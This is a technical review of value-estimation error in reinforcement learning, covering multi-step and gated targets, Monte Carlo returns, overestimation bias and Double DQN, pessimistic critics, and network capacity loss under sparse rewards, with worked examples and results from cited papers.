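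The experiment used two versions of DQN, both trained without discounting on locks of length H between 256 and 4,096. One used one-step targets. The other added up 64 real rewards before bootstrapping, which reduces the number of bootstraps on the longest lock from 4,096 to 64. Each version had a dataset that covered all states and both actions evenly, so neither had to explore or cope with missing data.

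The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's Q-values were much further from the true values, and its success rate fell faster as the lock got longer. Within an episode, its errors grew with distance from the goal, as expected from the identity. A larger network, a lower learning rate and a slower target network helped little or not at all. Park and colleagues concede that some untested combination of settings might work, though it would take a lot of computation.

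Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a similar lock and measured the RMSE over all state-action pairs after a million updates. On clean data, the error of one-step training grew by three orders of magnitude between H = 512 and H = 4,096. For a constant loss, their law predicts that a chain eight times as long would increase the error by a factor of only √8, or about 2.8. Even if all the residuals shared a sign, the error would grow only by a factor of eight. Most of the growth must therefore come from larger residuals.

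Unfinished training may be part of the reason. The correct value of the first state is −4,096 on the longest lock. The default setting that Xu and colleagues list moves the target network 0.5% of the way toward the main network at each update, so one-step estimates that start near zero can fall by only about 1 every 200 updates. Reaching −4,096 would take about 820,000 of the million updates even if the main network fitted its targets instantly. Park and colleagues used the same rate but trained for five million updates and still found large errors, so slow propagation is unlikely to be the only cause.

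They also tested multi-step targets on simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards and up to a billion recorded transitions. Switching from one-step to 25- or 50-step targets, with the same network, substantially improved success on many of the tasks. On a task with eight cubes, though, it was hard to get any success without also splitting the policy into one part that sets subgoals and another that reaches them, because long horizons make both the policy and the critic hard to learn.

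### The price of longer targets

An n-step target divides the number of bootstraps by n, but it also includes the rewards from the next n − 1 logged actions. If the target policy would have acted differently, the target describes the wrong behaviour. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) points out that a good action then gets a low target because of poor actions that came after it. If a robot reaches for a cup correctly and then knocks it over, a long target lowers the estimated value of the reach.

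The advantage of an action, Q − V, measures this cost. For a near-optimal target policy it is at most about zero, so the costs of the logged actions add up instead of cancelling. Xu and colleagues combine the two sources of error in one approximate formula:

RMSE² ≈ (H/n) × TD loss + (1 − 1/n)² H² A²

Here A is the average advantage of the logged actions that the targets include. The table gives the resulting RMSE for the 400-step chain, with a loss of 0.0001 for every n.

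| Steps per target | Perfect logged actions | Average cost 0.0001 per action | Average cost 0.001 per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

If each logged action lowers the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points on average, 100-step targets are still the best choice, but one-step targets are best if the average drop is 0.1 points.

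Xu and colleagues tested this on the lock by replacing some of the logged actions with wrong ones. Training with 64-step targets failed even at the lowest error rate, while one-step training was unaffected. At that rate, each action after the first was wrong with probability 0.002, so 88% of the 64-step sequences had no wrong actions. But a wrong action near the end of a 4,096-state lock adds almost 4,000 steps. A target for the right action in state 3,900 would therefore be too low by about 470 on average, even if the value estimate at the end of the 64 steps were perfect.

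An older remedy, importance sampling, weights each logged action by its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The weights multiply along the sequence, so their product has high variance over long horizons. The method also requires action probabilities, which are hard to compute for many recent robot policies.

The method of Xu and colleagues decides at each logged action whether to continue. Its target is

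Yₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) + γcₜ₊₁ [Yₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

where V and Q come from the target network and c is a gate, either 0 or 1. To set the gate, the method samples N actions from a model of the behaviour policy. If the critic values the logged action at least as highly as the best of these, the gate is 1, and the target takes in what the data show about the following steps. Otherwise the gate is 0 and the target stops after one step. On the lock, this method had a lower error than both one-step and 64-step training at every length once the data contained wrong actions.

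The gated method averaged a 74% success rate on six groups of simulated robot tasks, against 49% for the best ungated alternative, which used 8-step targets. Removing only the gate gave the worst average of all the methods compared. On eight longer tasks, a version that treats 25 actions as one decision reached 82%, against 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets, though with only one training run per task.

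It is less clear that the gate succeeds by shortening the chain of bootstraps. In the robot experiments, 77% of the targets covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six. Under the square-root law, an average of about 1.3 steps would reduce accumulated error by only about an eighth. Xu and colleagues attribute the gate's success to the choice of which targets to extend. On these tasks they measured success rates, which do not show how much more accurate the values became.

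The gate depends only on how the critic ranks actions, so it can let poor actions through if the critic ranks them wrongly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Abraham and colleagues keep one-step targets and use longer sequences only as bounds. The optimal value of an action cannot be lower than the expected return from following the logged actions for some steps and then acting optimally. When an estimate falls below the return implied by a logged sequence, an extra penalty raises it. Poor logged actions give only a weak bound, so they do not lower the estimate. A matching penalty lowers a later estimate when it implies a higher return from an earlier state than that state's estimated optimum.

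The penalty can miscalibrate values when outcomes are random, because the inequality applies to averages but training uses single sequences. If an action succeeds 10% of the time, each recorded success pushes its value up towards 1, but the penalty doesn't pull it down equally after failures. Abraham and colleagues note that random outcomes introduce such a bias.

When the task is to reach a given state, an even shorter chain of updates is possible. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai et al., 2025) estimates the distance between two states by combining estimates for the two halves of a path. In the best case, the number of successive updates grows with the logarithm of the path length, so a path of 4,096 steps needs about 12 updates instead of 4,096.

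### Monte Carlo returns

Extending the target to the end of the episode removes bootstrapping, so residuals no longer accumulate. The remaining error comes from the randomness of individual returns. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) shows that the variance of a Monte Carlo estimate is the sum of contributions from successive parts of the trajectory.

In a task that gives a reward of 1 for success, with γ = 1 and a 50% chance of success from the start, the variance of one return is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the chance has moved to either 90% or 10% by the halfway point, the first half contributes 0.16 to the variance and the second half 0.09. A target that bootstraps at the halfway point avoids the 0.09, because the estimate there already averages over many episodes. This helps only if that estimate is accurate.

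With a single reward for success, the variance of the return never exceeds 0.25, however long the episode is, whereas 400 independent rewards with a variance of 0.25 each would give a return with a variance of 100. Long horizons are therefore less of a problem for Monte Carlo estimates in this kind of sparse task than is often assumed. The average of seven rollouts from the same state and action has a standard error of 0.19, about the same as the RMSE of the bootstrapped critic in the 400-step example. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 2,500 rollouts, however, and they must follow the target policy, because returns from old data reflect the behaviour policy.

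Quillen, Jang and colleagues (2018) compared bootstrapped and Monte Carlo training in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, using a simulated task with a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end of at most 15 steps. Their datasets began with 10,000 to a million grasps by a random policy. Bootstrapped double Q-learning worked better with little data, which they attribute partly to its lower variance. With the most data, Monte Carlo training did slightly better on the harder version, where the robot had to pick a particular object out of clutter. Correcting the Monte Carlo returns for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the one being learned made surprisingly little difference in most cases. Bootstrapping errors have at most 15 steps to build up, so this is a mild test of the horizon problem.

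In *TD or not TD*, Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) varied reward sparsity and delay separately in a maze based on the game Doom, where an agent collects health kits to stay alive. Their Monte Carlo method predicted rewards over at most the next 32 steps. In the sparsest version, an agent acting at random found a kit once every 6,440 steps. The Monte Carlo agent still performed as well as one trained with 20-step bootstrapped targets, and clearly better than one trained with 5-step targets. Delaying each reward by two steps reduced the performance of the Monte Carlo and 20-step agents by 8–12% and that of the 5-step agents by 30–40%. Every method failed at a delay of 32 steps.

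The result reversed when the episode ended with the first kit, so that the only reward came at the end. The agent trained on 20-step bootstrapped targets finished with an average health of 75.9, against 43.3 for the Monte Carlo agent. Amiranashvili and colleagues attribute this to the limited prediction horizon, which lets a final reward contribute to only one update per episode. The Monte Carlo agent's lower score thus comes from cutting returns off at 32 steps and is not evidence against learning from complete returns. When they lengthened the bootstrapped targets towards the full return, performance peaked at 20 steps and then declined, probably because the variance grew. Those trials used tasks with many rewards per episode, where the variance of the return is not capped at 0.25.

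## Overestimation from choosing the highest estimate

The maximum in the Q-learning target tends to make value errors positive, and errors add up fastest when they share a sign. A greedy policy's value error is a sum of residuals at the actions the policy takes. The policy chooses the actions with the highest estimates, which are often the ones whose errors happened to be positive. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the resulting overestimation maximisation bias, and Nagarajan and colleagues note that decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse.

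### Why the maximum is too high

Suppose two actions each succeed half the time, so both true values are 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Both estimates are right on average, but the higher one is 0.6 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.55. Q-learning uses the higher estimate in the target for the previous state, which makes that target 0.05 too high on average before discounting.

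Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz studied this effect in 1993 for errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε. In a state with m actions, the average overestimation of the target is at most

γ ε (m − 1)/(m + 1)

The bias reaches this limit when all m actions have the same true value. The m errors then divide the interval from −ε to +ε into m + 1 pieces with an average length of 2ε/(m + 1). The highest error is therefore ε − 2ε/(m + 1) = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, and discounting multiplies it by γ. If one action is better than the rest by at least 2ε, no error can change which estimate is highest, and the bias is zero.

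The full Atari action set has 18 actions. With errors within ±0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bias is up to 0.99 × 0.05 × 17/19 = 0.044 per backup (an update that carries a value back one step). With two actions, it is at most 0.0165. If all 18 actions tie in every state and the errors are independent at each backup, the bias reaches about 0.42 after ten backups in a row and approaches 4.4 over a very long chain, even though the return in a task with a single reward of 1 cannot exceed 1.

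Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a lower bound that holds whatever causes the errors. Suppose that all m actions in a state have the true value V, that their errors sum to zero, and that the mean squared error is C, which is above zero. Then

max Q ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1))

To see why, let M be the largest error and n the number of positive errors. Since the errors sum to zero, n is at most m − 1. The positive errors total at most nM, so the negative errors total at most nM in absolute value. The squares of the positive errors sum to at most nM², and those of the negative errors to at most (nM)². All the squares sum to mC, so mC ≤ n(n + 1)M² ≤ m(m − 1)M², which gives M ≥ √(C/(m − 1)).

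For 18 actions and errors of the same typical size as before, the guaranteed minimum overestimation is only 0.007 before discounting, while evenly spread errors produce an average of 0.045. The guaranteed minimum shrinks as the number of actions grows because it has to cover an unusual case, in which every action but one has the same small positive error. With more typical errors, the overestimation grows with the number of actions.

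Errors that aren't random can also cause overestimation. Van Hasselt and colleagues built a noise-free example with ten equally good actions and fitted a polynomial to each action's exact values at a few states. The set of states differed slightly for each action, so the curves differed between those states, and the highest curve was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched all the given values but was less accurate between them, which increased the overestimation.

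### Near-ties far from the reward

Sparse rewards should increase this bias, because the actions' true values are often nearly equal far from a reward. In the earlier example of a long corridor, with an exit worth 1 and γ = 0.99, a step in the wrong direction lowers the value by only about 2%, which is a tiny gap when the value is small. The table shows the average overestimation of the maximum for two actions with errors uniformly distributed within ±0.05.

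| Steps until the reward | Value of the right step | Value of the wrong step | Overestimation of the maximum | As a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 69 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.012 | 2.4% |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.015 | 11% |
| 458 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 165% |

The overestimation roughly doubles with distance from the reward, while the true value shrinks to a hundredth. At 458 steps away, noise almost entirely determines which estimate is higher.

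This is an inference from the formula, not a measured result. The Atari studies cited below report errors averaged over all the states an agent visits, so they don't show how the bias varies with distance from a reward. The table also assumes that errors are the same size everywhere. If a network outputs almost exactly 0 in all states far from a reward, its errors there are smaller and so is the bias. Some actions, such as stepping off a cliff and ending the episode, matter at any distance from a reward.

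Overestimation can be larger when data is scarce. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small problem in which an agent chooses among k equally good actions with noisy rewards, after trying each one N times. The overestimation bias is at least proportional to σ√(log k)/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Four times as many trials halve this lower bound, while going from 2 actions to 18 roughly doubles it. The proof assumes normally distributed rewards, so it does not directly cover a reward that is either 0 or 1.

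### Double Q-learning and Double DQN

The maximum uses the same estimates to choose an action and to value it. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, separates these two jobs by keeping two tables, Q₁ and Q₂. After each transition from s to s′, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one table at random to update, say Q₁.
2. It finds the action a* with the highest value in Q₁ at the next state s′.
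3. It looks up the value of that action in the other table and forms the target r + γQ₂(s′, a*).
4. It moves Q₁(s, a) towards the target and leaves Q₂ unchanged.

If the errors in the two tables are independent, a positive error in Q₁ no longer inflates the target. In the example with two actions worth 0.5, the action with the highest Q₁ estimate is still usually overestimated in Q₁, but its Q₂ estimate is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability and averages 0.5.

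Double DQN gets a similar effect from the two networks that DQN already has. The main network chooses the action and the target network, written Q⁻ here, supplies its value:

r + γQ⁻(s′, argmax Q(s′, a′))

Ordinary DQN uses the target network, Q⁻, both to choose the next action and to estimate its value. Double DQN chooses the action with the main network instead, but this separates the two steps only partly, because the target network is an older copy of the main one and shares many of its errors. Just after each copy, the two networks are identical, so the update is the same as in ordinary Q-learning. In a tuned version, van Hasselt and colleagues therefore copied the network every 30,000 frames instead of every 10,000, which gives the two more time to differ.

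### Atari results in 2015 and 2025

Van Hasselt and colleagues showed in 2015 that overestimation is common in deep reinforcement learning. They compared DQN's value estimates with the discounted returns its trained policies obtained, and found overestimation in all 49 games, though the amount varied widely. This happened even though the deterministic games and flexible network favoured accurate values.

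In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its value estimates rose, and the estimates rose so far that the plots needed a logarithmic scale. Double DQN was much more stable in both games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, Double DQN scored 180% in Asterix, compared with 70% for DQN. Its median score over all 49 games was 114.7%, compared with 93.5% for DQN.

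Because DQN and Double DQN differed only in their targets and the settings had been chosen for DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation was harming DQN's policies. The comparison is good evidence that the new target improves performance, but weaker evidence that reducing overestimation is the reason, because a new target can also change learning in other ways. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns.

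Ten years later, Nagarajan and colleagues found that Double DQN still overestimates on most of 57 Atari games. They tested two variants closer to the original double Q-learning. Both train two sets of Q-values and use each set to compute targets for the other. The variant with a single network and two sets of outputs overestimated slightly but consistently less than Double DQN, while the variant with two separate networks mostly underestimated.

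Both variants scored higher than Double DQN in aggregate. The shared network had the best median across games, and the separate networks had the best mean. Results for individual games varied much more, as these average final scores from five training runs show.

| Game | Double DQN | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 12,052 | 21,892 | 28,346 |
| Wizard of Wor | 4,118 | 6,086 | 7,121 |
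| Seaquest | 5,777 | 20,940 | 8,623 |
| H.E.R.O. | 26,508 | 18,702 | 13,612 |
| Freeway | 18 | 34 | 32 |
| Venture | 631 | 1,178 | 0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three games, known for sparse rewards, show no consistent pattern. Both variants did better in Freeway, only the shared network did better in Venture, and none of the three algorithms scored in Montezuma's Revenge. Three games are too few to tell whether reducing the bias helps more or less when rewards are rare.

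The variants updated each set of Q-values only half as often as Double DQN, which could by itself slow the build-up of bias. Nagarajan and colleagues checked this on 11 games by doubling the update rate. The separate networks still overestimated less than Double DQN in every game, and the shared network overestimated no more than Double DQN in all but one or two. However, the higher update rate usually lowered scores.

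Nagarajan and colleagues also tried giving each set of Q-values its own replay buffer, so that the two would share fewer errors. With a shared network, this reduced overestimation and left performance roughly unchanged, but with separate networks it made performance poor in almost all 11 games. They conclude that linking the two sets less closely reduces overestimation but makes reliable performance harder to get. They do not claim that lower overestimation caused the higher scores. In Battle Zone, separate networks at the higher update rate diverged downwards, so removing overestimation does not guarantee stability.

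### The underestimation that remains

Double Q-learning tends to underestimate the maximum value when the actions' true values differ. Suppose two actions have true values of 0.8 and 0.7, and Q₁ ranks the worse action first 30% of the time. The Q₂ estimates of the chosen actions then average 0.77, below the true maximum of 0.8.

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, show that this underestimation can sustain itself. In their example, an agent can stay in the first of two states for a reward of 1.1 per step, or leave for a reward of 1. The second state pays 1 per step for ever. With γ = 0.99, the first state is worth 110 if the agent always stays, and the second is worth 100. Each update adds a random error between −1 and +1 to every estimate. There are three values for the first state at which the average update changes nothing:

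| Value of the first state | Target for staying | Target for leaving | Chance that staying ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.16 | 100.26 | 100 | 62% |
| 101.16 | 101.25 | 100 | 93% |
| 110 | 110 | 100 | 100% |

In the top row, the two targets are so close that errors often reverse their order. As a result, the agent's estimate uses the value of leaving in 38% of cases, which keeps the first state's value low and the targets close together. At the correct value of 110, the targets are 10 apart, and the errors can't reverse their order.

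Ren and colleagues prove that each of these values is the true value of some policy that chooses at random. The estimate of 100.16 is accurate for an agent that leaves 38% of the time, but it is almost 10 below what the agent could achieve.

In simulations with a similar level of noise, nearly a third of 1,000 runs had not found the best solution after 200,000 updates. A run can escape the trap through a series of lucky errors, but this may take a long time. The rewards in this example are not sparse, but a distant reward could plausibly create a similar trap, because the trap depends on the difference in value between actions being small compared with the noise.

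The remedy sets a floor under the target. The algorithm groups recorded states that look alike, builds a small table from them and solves for the best values in that table. It then uses the usual target or the table's value, whichever is higher. In the two-state example, a floor of 100.5 was enough to free the agent, even though the correct value is 110. The method also improved learning on a range of Atari games. A floor that is too high would bring back overestimation, so the table's values need to be conservative.

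Döring and colleagues point out that Q-learning and double Q-learning can fail on different parts of the same problem. An agent may overestimate a noisy region and keep going there, or underestimate a good route and avoid it. Since a uniform error doesn't change the agent's choices, they focus on differences in bias between actions. Their method predicts a distribution of returns for each action instead of just an average. The target gives more weight to double Q-learning when an action's distribution is unusually wide compared with those of the other actions, and more to ordinary Q-learning when it is unusually narrow.

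This mixture had lower bias than either method in a small grid world with a noisy region and a false goal. On ten Atari games, it scored higher overall than both and never failed completely. On simulated robots, it improved on both but did far worse than a simpler correction that uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Neither Döring and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues present their Atari results as a test of sparse rewards.

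### Using the lower of two critics

Actor-critic methods have a similar bias even without an explicit maximum. Training moves the actor towards actions with high critic estimates, including actions whose estimates are high by mistake. TD3, an actor-critic algorithm from 2018, trains two critics that start from different random weights and puts the lower estimate into the target for both:

r + γ min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)]

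Here a′ is the actor's action. Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates prevents extreme overestimation, but the size of the correction depends only on how much the critics disagree. If an action is worth 0.5 and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the lower one averages 0.45. This is 0.05 too low unless the actor's tendency to choose overestimated actions has already raised the estimates by about that much.

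*A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan, 2024) describes a more general correction, which subtracts β times the critics' standard deviation from their average estimate, where β is the level of pessimism. With two critics, β = 1 gives the lower of their two estimates. If the average is already too low, any positive β makes the error worse. In the paper's experiments, a pessimistic agent did best on the Humanoid robot and an optimistic one did best on the Hopper.

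A fixed correction could be especially damaging when the reward is distant, because it is subtracted again at every backup. Suppose the two critics scatter evenly around their target and always differ by 0.1, so that the lower one is 0.05 below the target. With γ = 0.99, the estimated value only 19 steps from a guaranteed reward of 1 would be below zero, while the correct value is 0.83. This calculation ignores the actor's upward bias and assumes that the critics never agree, so it shows a possible risk, not a typical outcome.

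### Adjusting the correction during training

The right amount of pessimism varies between tasks and over time, so some methods adjust it during training. The algorithm in *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) compares the Q-values for about the last 5,000 actions with the discounted returns that followed. It lowers a parameter that sets the level of future targets if the Q-values are too high on average, and raises it if they are too low.

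Returns are noisy, but they affect training only through this one slowly changing parameter. The targets still come from bootstrapping, which keeps their variance low. In the main version, five critics each predict a distribution of returns, and the parameter determines how many of the highest predictions the algorithm drops before computing the target.

On six simulated robots, this gave a lower average value error than dropping any fixed number tested. The number dropped differed between robots and changed during training. The method also learned 12 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark much faster than soft actor-critic, with a higher final success rate.

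These tests use dense rewards. The six robots earn reward at nearly every step, and Meta-World's standard rewards guide the arm towards its goal throughout the episode. With a single reward for success, the comparison would be much noisier. A Meta-World episode lasts 500 steps, so 5,000 actions cover about ten episodes. If a robot succeeds once in 50 attempts, 82% of such batches contain no success. A calibrated critic would look too optimistic in each of these batches, and the algorithm would lower its targets until a rare success pushed them back up. Using more episodes would reduce these swings but slow the correction.

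A single parameter also applies to the whole task, so if a critic overestimates values far from the reward and underestimates them near it, the errors can cancel in the average and leave the parameter unchanged.

Nauman and colleagues adjust β without needing complete returns. Their method places a small random share of transitions in a validation buffer, which the actor and critics never train on. It then adjusts β to reduce the squared gap between the critics' average estimate and the pessimistic one-step target on those transitions. Keeping these data separate makes β less likely to fit the critics' training errors.

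In the version accepted for the 2025 IJCAI conference, Nauman and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated movement and robot-arm tasks. The method outperformed a strong baseline by 48% with 2 training updates per environment step and by 27% with 16. It also had the lowest value error of the algorithms they compared. Setting data aside did little harm. On four tasks, agents that left up to an eighth of their transitions unused eventually caught up with agents that trained on all of them.

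Nauman and colleagues do not present these tasks as a test of sparse rewards either, and their method may not work as well there. It assumes that the critics' average is roughly correct for recorded actions, a limitation they acknowledge. An error that is the same all along a path, such as the 0.2 in the earlier 400-step example, also barely changes the one-step gaps. If all the critics share that error, changing β would not help, because β only scales the disagreement between them.

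## Value estimates when success is rare in the training data

All three algorithms that Nagarajan and colleagues compared scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past several hazards and collect a key before earning any points. An agent that explores with random actions rarely gets that far. Some evaluation games ran for the full 30 minutes because the agent avoided losing, but survival earns no points. When every return is 0, a Q-value of 0 is an accurate forecast of the agent's return, but it doesn't indicate what a better player could score.

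### Before the first success

A value of 0 can mean that the current policy will fail or that no policy could succeed. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each. Completing it earns a reward of 1, and one wrong action ends the episode without a reward. With γ = 1, a policy that picks at random succeeds about once in a million episodes, so its true value at the start is about 0.000001, while the optimal value is 1. A critic that outputs 0 at the start is therefore off by about 0.000001 for the random policy and by 1 for the optimal policy.

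Q-learning is meant to estimate the optimal value, but data without rewards cannot raise its estimates above 0. If every estimate is 0, every target is also 0, and the Bellman residual is zero on all the transitions the agent has seen, because none of them includes the reward that would show the estimates are wrong.

*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) gives evidence that the zero scores in Montezuma's Revenge were due to the agent rather than the game. A Double DQN agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions earned no reward throughout training. With an extra term in its training loss and the same exploration method, it eventually overtook Rainbow, a stronger DQN variant that explores in a more sophisticated way.

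*Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) shows a similar contrast in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. In two example episodes, a successful agent's value estimate rose as the agent approached the goal, while a baseline agent stayed near its starting point and its value estimate fluctuated without a trend. The baseline's value estimates gave no indication that the goal was reachable, although the other agent reached it.

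Other states do have a true value of 0. In *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without a reset after every attempt, success rates peaked just after each reset of the scene and then declined, because the robots got stuck in situations from which they could no longer complete the task. Resetting all stuck scenes at every change of task raised the success rate from 14% to 64%. A value of 0 in a stuck scene is correct for every policy, unless the environment includes a person who resets the scene.

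A single success from a state proves that its optimal value is above 0, whichever policy achieved it. Failures only put an upper bound on the value of the policy that failed. After 300 failures in a row from that state, we can be 95% confident that this policy succeeds less than 1% of the time, but a better policy might still succeed every time.

Q-values before the first success may not be close to 0, because a network with random initial weights starts with arbitrary outputs. If it outputs 0.1 everywhere, the discount factor is 0.99 and no episode ends, every target is 0.99 × 0.1, and the estimates shrink by only 1% each time the target network copies the main one. Halving them would take 69 copies, or about two million steps at the rate Nagarajan and colleagues used for Double DQN. Terminal states speed up the decline because their targets are exactly 0, but an agent that survives for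 30 minutes at a time seldom reaches one.

### What training on zeros does to a network

Long training on zero targets can also make a network worse at learning from a later reward. Lyle and colleagues call the declining ability to fit new targets "capacity loss". To measure it, they saved copies of DQN-type agents during training and trained each copy to reproduce the outputs of a random network. On average, later copies did modestly worse after the same number of updates.

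They also examined the network's features, the outputs of its last hidden layer. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of these features, so the network can quickly assign different values to two states only if their features differ. Feature rank counts the independent directions in which the features differ appreciably from zero over a sample of states. It was lower in Montezuma's Revenge than in Pong, where rewards are frequent, and it declined consistently during training only in sparse-reward games. In some agents the features collapsed almost completely.

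Training without reward can shrink a network's features towards zero. In a network with one feature φ and a fixed output weight w, the value estimate is wφ. If there is no reward and the next state has the same feature, the target is 0.99wφ, so each update shrinks φ a little. Lyle and colleagues prove a more general version for an idealised linear model with infinitely many outputs, where all features go to zero if the policy never earns a reward. Real networks differ from this model, but the most severe collapse occurred in an agent with many outputs per action, all of which had to fit zero.

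Shrinking features can also stop learning. Many networks use units that output 0 for every negative input, and such a unit stops updating if its input is negative in every state. Two networks that both output Q-values of 0 can therefore respond very differently to a first reward. If only the final weights are zero, the reward can change the outputs quickly, but if the hidden units have stopped updating, it may hardly change them at all. The two networks would get identical results on a calibration test, and both would have a low training loss.

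The extra loss term that helped the Montezuma's Revenge agent counteracts this collapse. It adds ten outputs to the network and trains them to keep matching 100 times their initial values. Giving the final layer fixed random features did not help, so the benefit seems to come from the term's effect on the earlier layers. The term slowed learning in some other games, including Asteroids. Lyle and colleagues conclude that a high enough feature rank appears necessary but not sufficient for progress.

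More recent work supports the second half of that conclusion. In *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026), a different regulariser raised feature rank and reduced the share of dormant (nearly inactive) neurons in Freeway, a sparse-reward game, but scores did not improve and one algorithm collapsed completely. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues note in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that many measurements correlate with loss of plasticity (now the usual name for a network's declining ability to learn), but that its causes remain unclear.

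Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, studied an agent in a maze with no task reward, where one critic predicted how much novelty the agent could reach. As the agent explored, the share of dormant neurons grew and the agent eventually stopped finding new places. Periodically moving the weights part of the way towards new random values prevented this. The method resets only the parts of the network used for exploration, so the agent keeps any task values it has learned. These networks were trained on a changing novelty signal, so the experiment doesn't show what constant zero targets would do.

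Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found plasticity loss most pronounced early in training on three simulated control tasks. They did not test whether this holds when rewards are sparse, but if it does, much of the damage would occur before the first success.

An agent can also lose nearly all its reward after it has learned to succeed. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in a series of five auctions, where bids below a threshold win nothing. At one learning rate, all three runs of an actor-critic agent improved, then dropped to almost no reward for the rest of training. Near one such collapse, the critic wrongly ranked losing bids above winning ones. Winning bids were still available, but the agent had nearly stopped making them, so it had little data to correct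 the critic. Kumar and colleagues distinguish this from the usual sparse-reward problem because the reward can be easy to find at first.

### Training on too many successes

Once an agent has a few successes, designers often oversample them in training. This speeds up learning but can inflate the value estimates. Suppose 2% of an agent's episodes succeed, the only reward is 1 for success, and γ = 1. If successes make up half of the training episodes, the Monte Carlo targets at the start state average 0.5, and a network that fits them well will estimate a value of about 0.5 instead of the correct 0.02.

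This selection makes a successful episode 49 times as likely to enter the sample as a failed one. In every state, it therefore multiplies the odds of success by 49:

| True chance of success from a state | Average Monte Carlo target |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 98% |

The ranking of the states does not change, so the values can still discriminate well. If all the episodes come from the target policy, the average value is also easy to correct. Weighting each success by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each failure by 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 brings the average value at the start back to 0.02. This weighting does not work if the successes are human demonstrations, because those returns come from the person's policy rather than the target policy.

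One-step targets avoid the bias if each action in a given state always leads to the same next state and reward. Copying such a transition 49 times gives 49 identical targets, so the average target stays the same. The 2% success rate must then come from randomness in the policy or the starting state. The target must also use the action that the target policy would take next. If it uses the recorded next action, successful episodes contribute too many good actions and the bias returns.

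When transitions are random, one-step targets have the same problem as Monte Carlo returns. If an action leads to a winning state 2% of the time and a losing state otherwise, the selected data contain both outcomes equally often, so the average target is 0.5. The problem remains when the risk is spread over many steps. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, each with an 82.2% chance of avoiding failure, so 2% of episodes succeed. In the selected data, the apparent chances of avoiding failure at each step multiply to exactly 0.5, the share of successful episodes.

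A neural network can have this problem even in a deterministic environment. If the network can't distinguish two states and only one leads to success, it predicts a weighted average of their values for both. The weights depend on how often each state appears in the training sample.

Prioritised replay, which samples transitions more often if their TD errors are large, can favour successes even when this isn't intended. If an action succeeds immediately 2% of the time and its estimate is correctly 0.02, the error has magnitude 0.98 for a success and 0.02 for a failure. When the sampling probability is proportional to this magnitude, successes make up half of the sample, since 0.02 × 0.98 equals 0.98 × 0.02. The estimate then rises until the upward and downward updates balance, at 0.125. The standard method includes weights that can correct this bias, but only cancel it completely at full strength.

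Relabelling goals has a similar effect in environments with random transitions. Hindsight experience replay (2017) takes an episode that missed its goal and stores it again as if the agent had been aiming for the place it reached. When transitions are deterministic, the relabelled episode is valid evidence about how to reach that place. But suppose a robot throws a ball that lands in one of 50 bins at random. Relabelling turns every throw into a success, although the true chance of hitting any chosen bin is 2%. If half the throws in the training data are original and half are relabelled, the average target is 0.51.

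### Demonstrations as targets

In *Monte Carlo Augmented Actor-Critic for Sparse Reward Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wilcox, Dedieu and colleagues (2022) used demonstrations to raise values that bootstrapping had left too low. Their method fills the replay buffer with demonstrations and trains the critic towards either the usual one-step target or the recorded episode's return, whichever is higher.

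They tracked the Monte Carlo values and the one-step targets on samples from the replay buffer. On successful trajectories, the Monte Carlo values were much higher than the one-step targets early in training, and the two later converged to similar levels. On failed trajectories, the Monte Carlo values stayed at their minimum. In a task with a reward of −1 per step until success and γ = 0.99, this minimum is −100, because the method calculates returns as if the last reward repeated forever. The one-step target was always higher on these trajectories, so the method left it unchanged.

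These measurements support the claim that one-step targets spread a distant reward too slowly at first. But they compare training targets with one another, not with fresh returns from the current policy, so they do not show that the resulting Q-values were calibrated.

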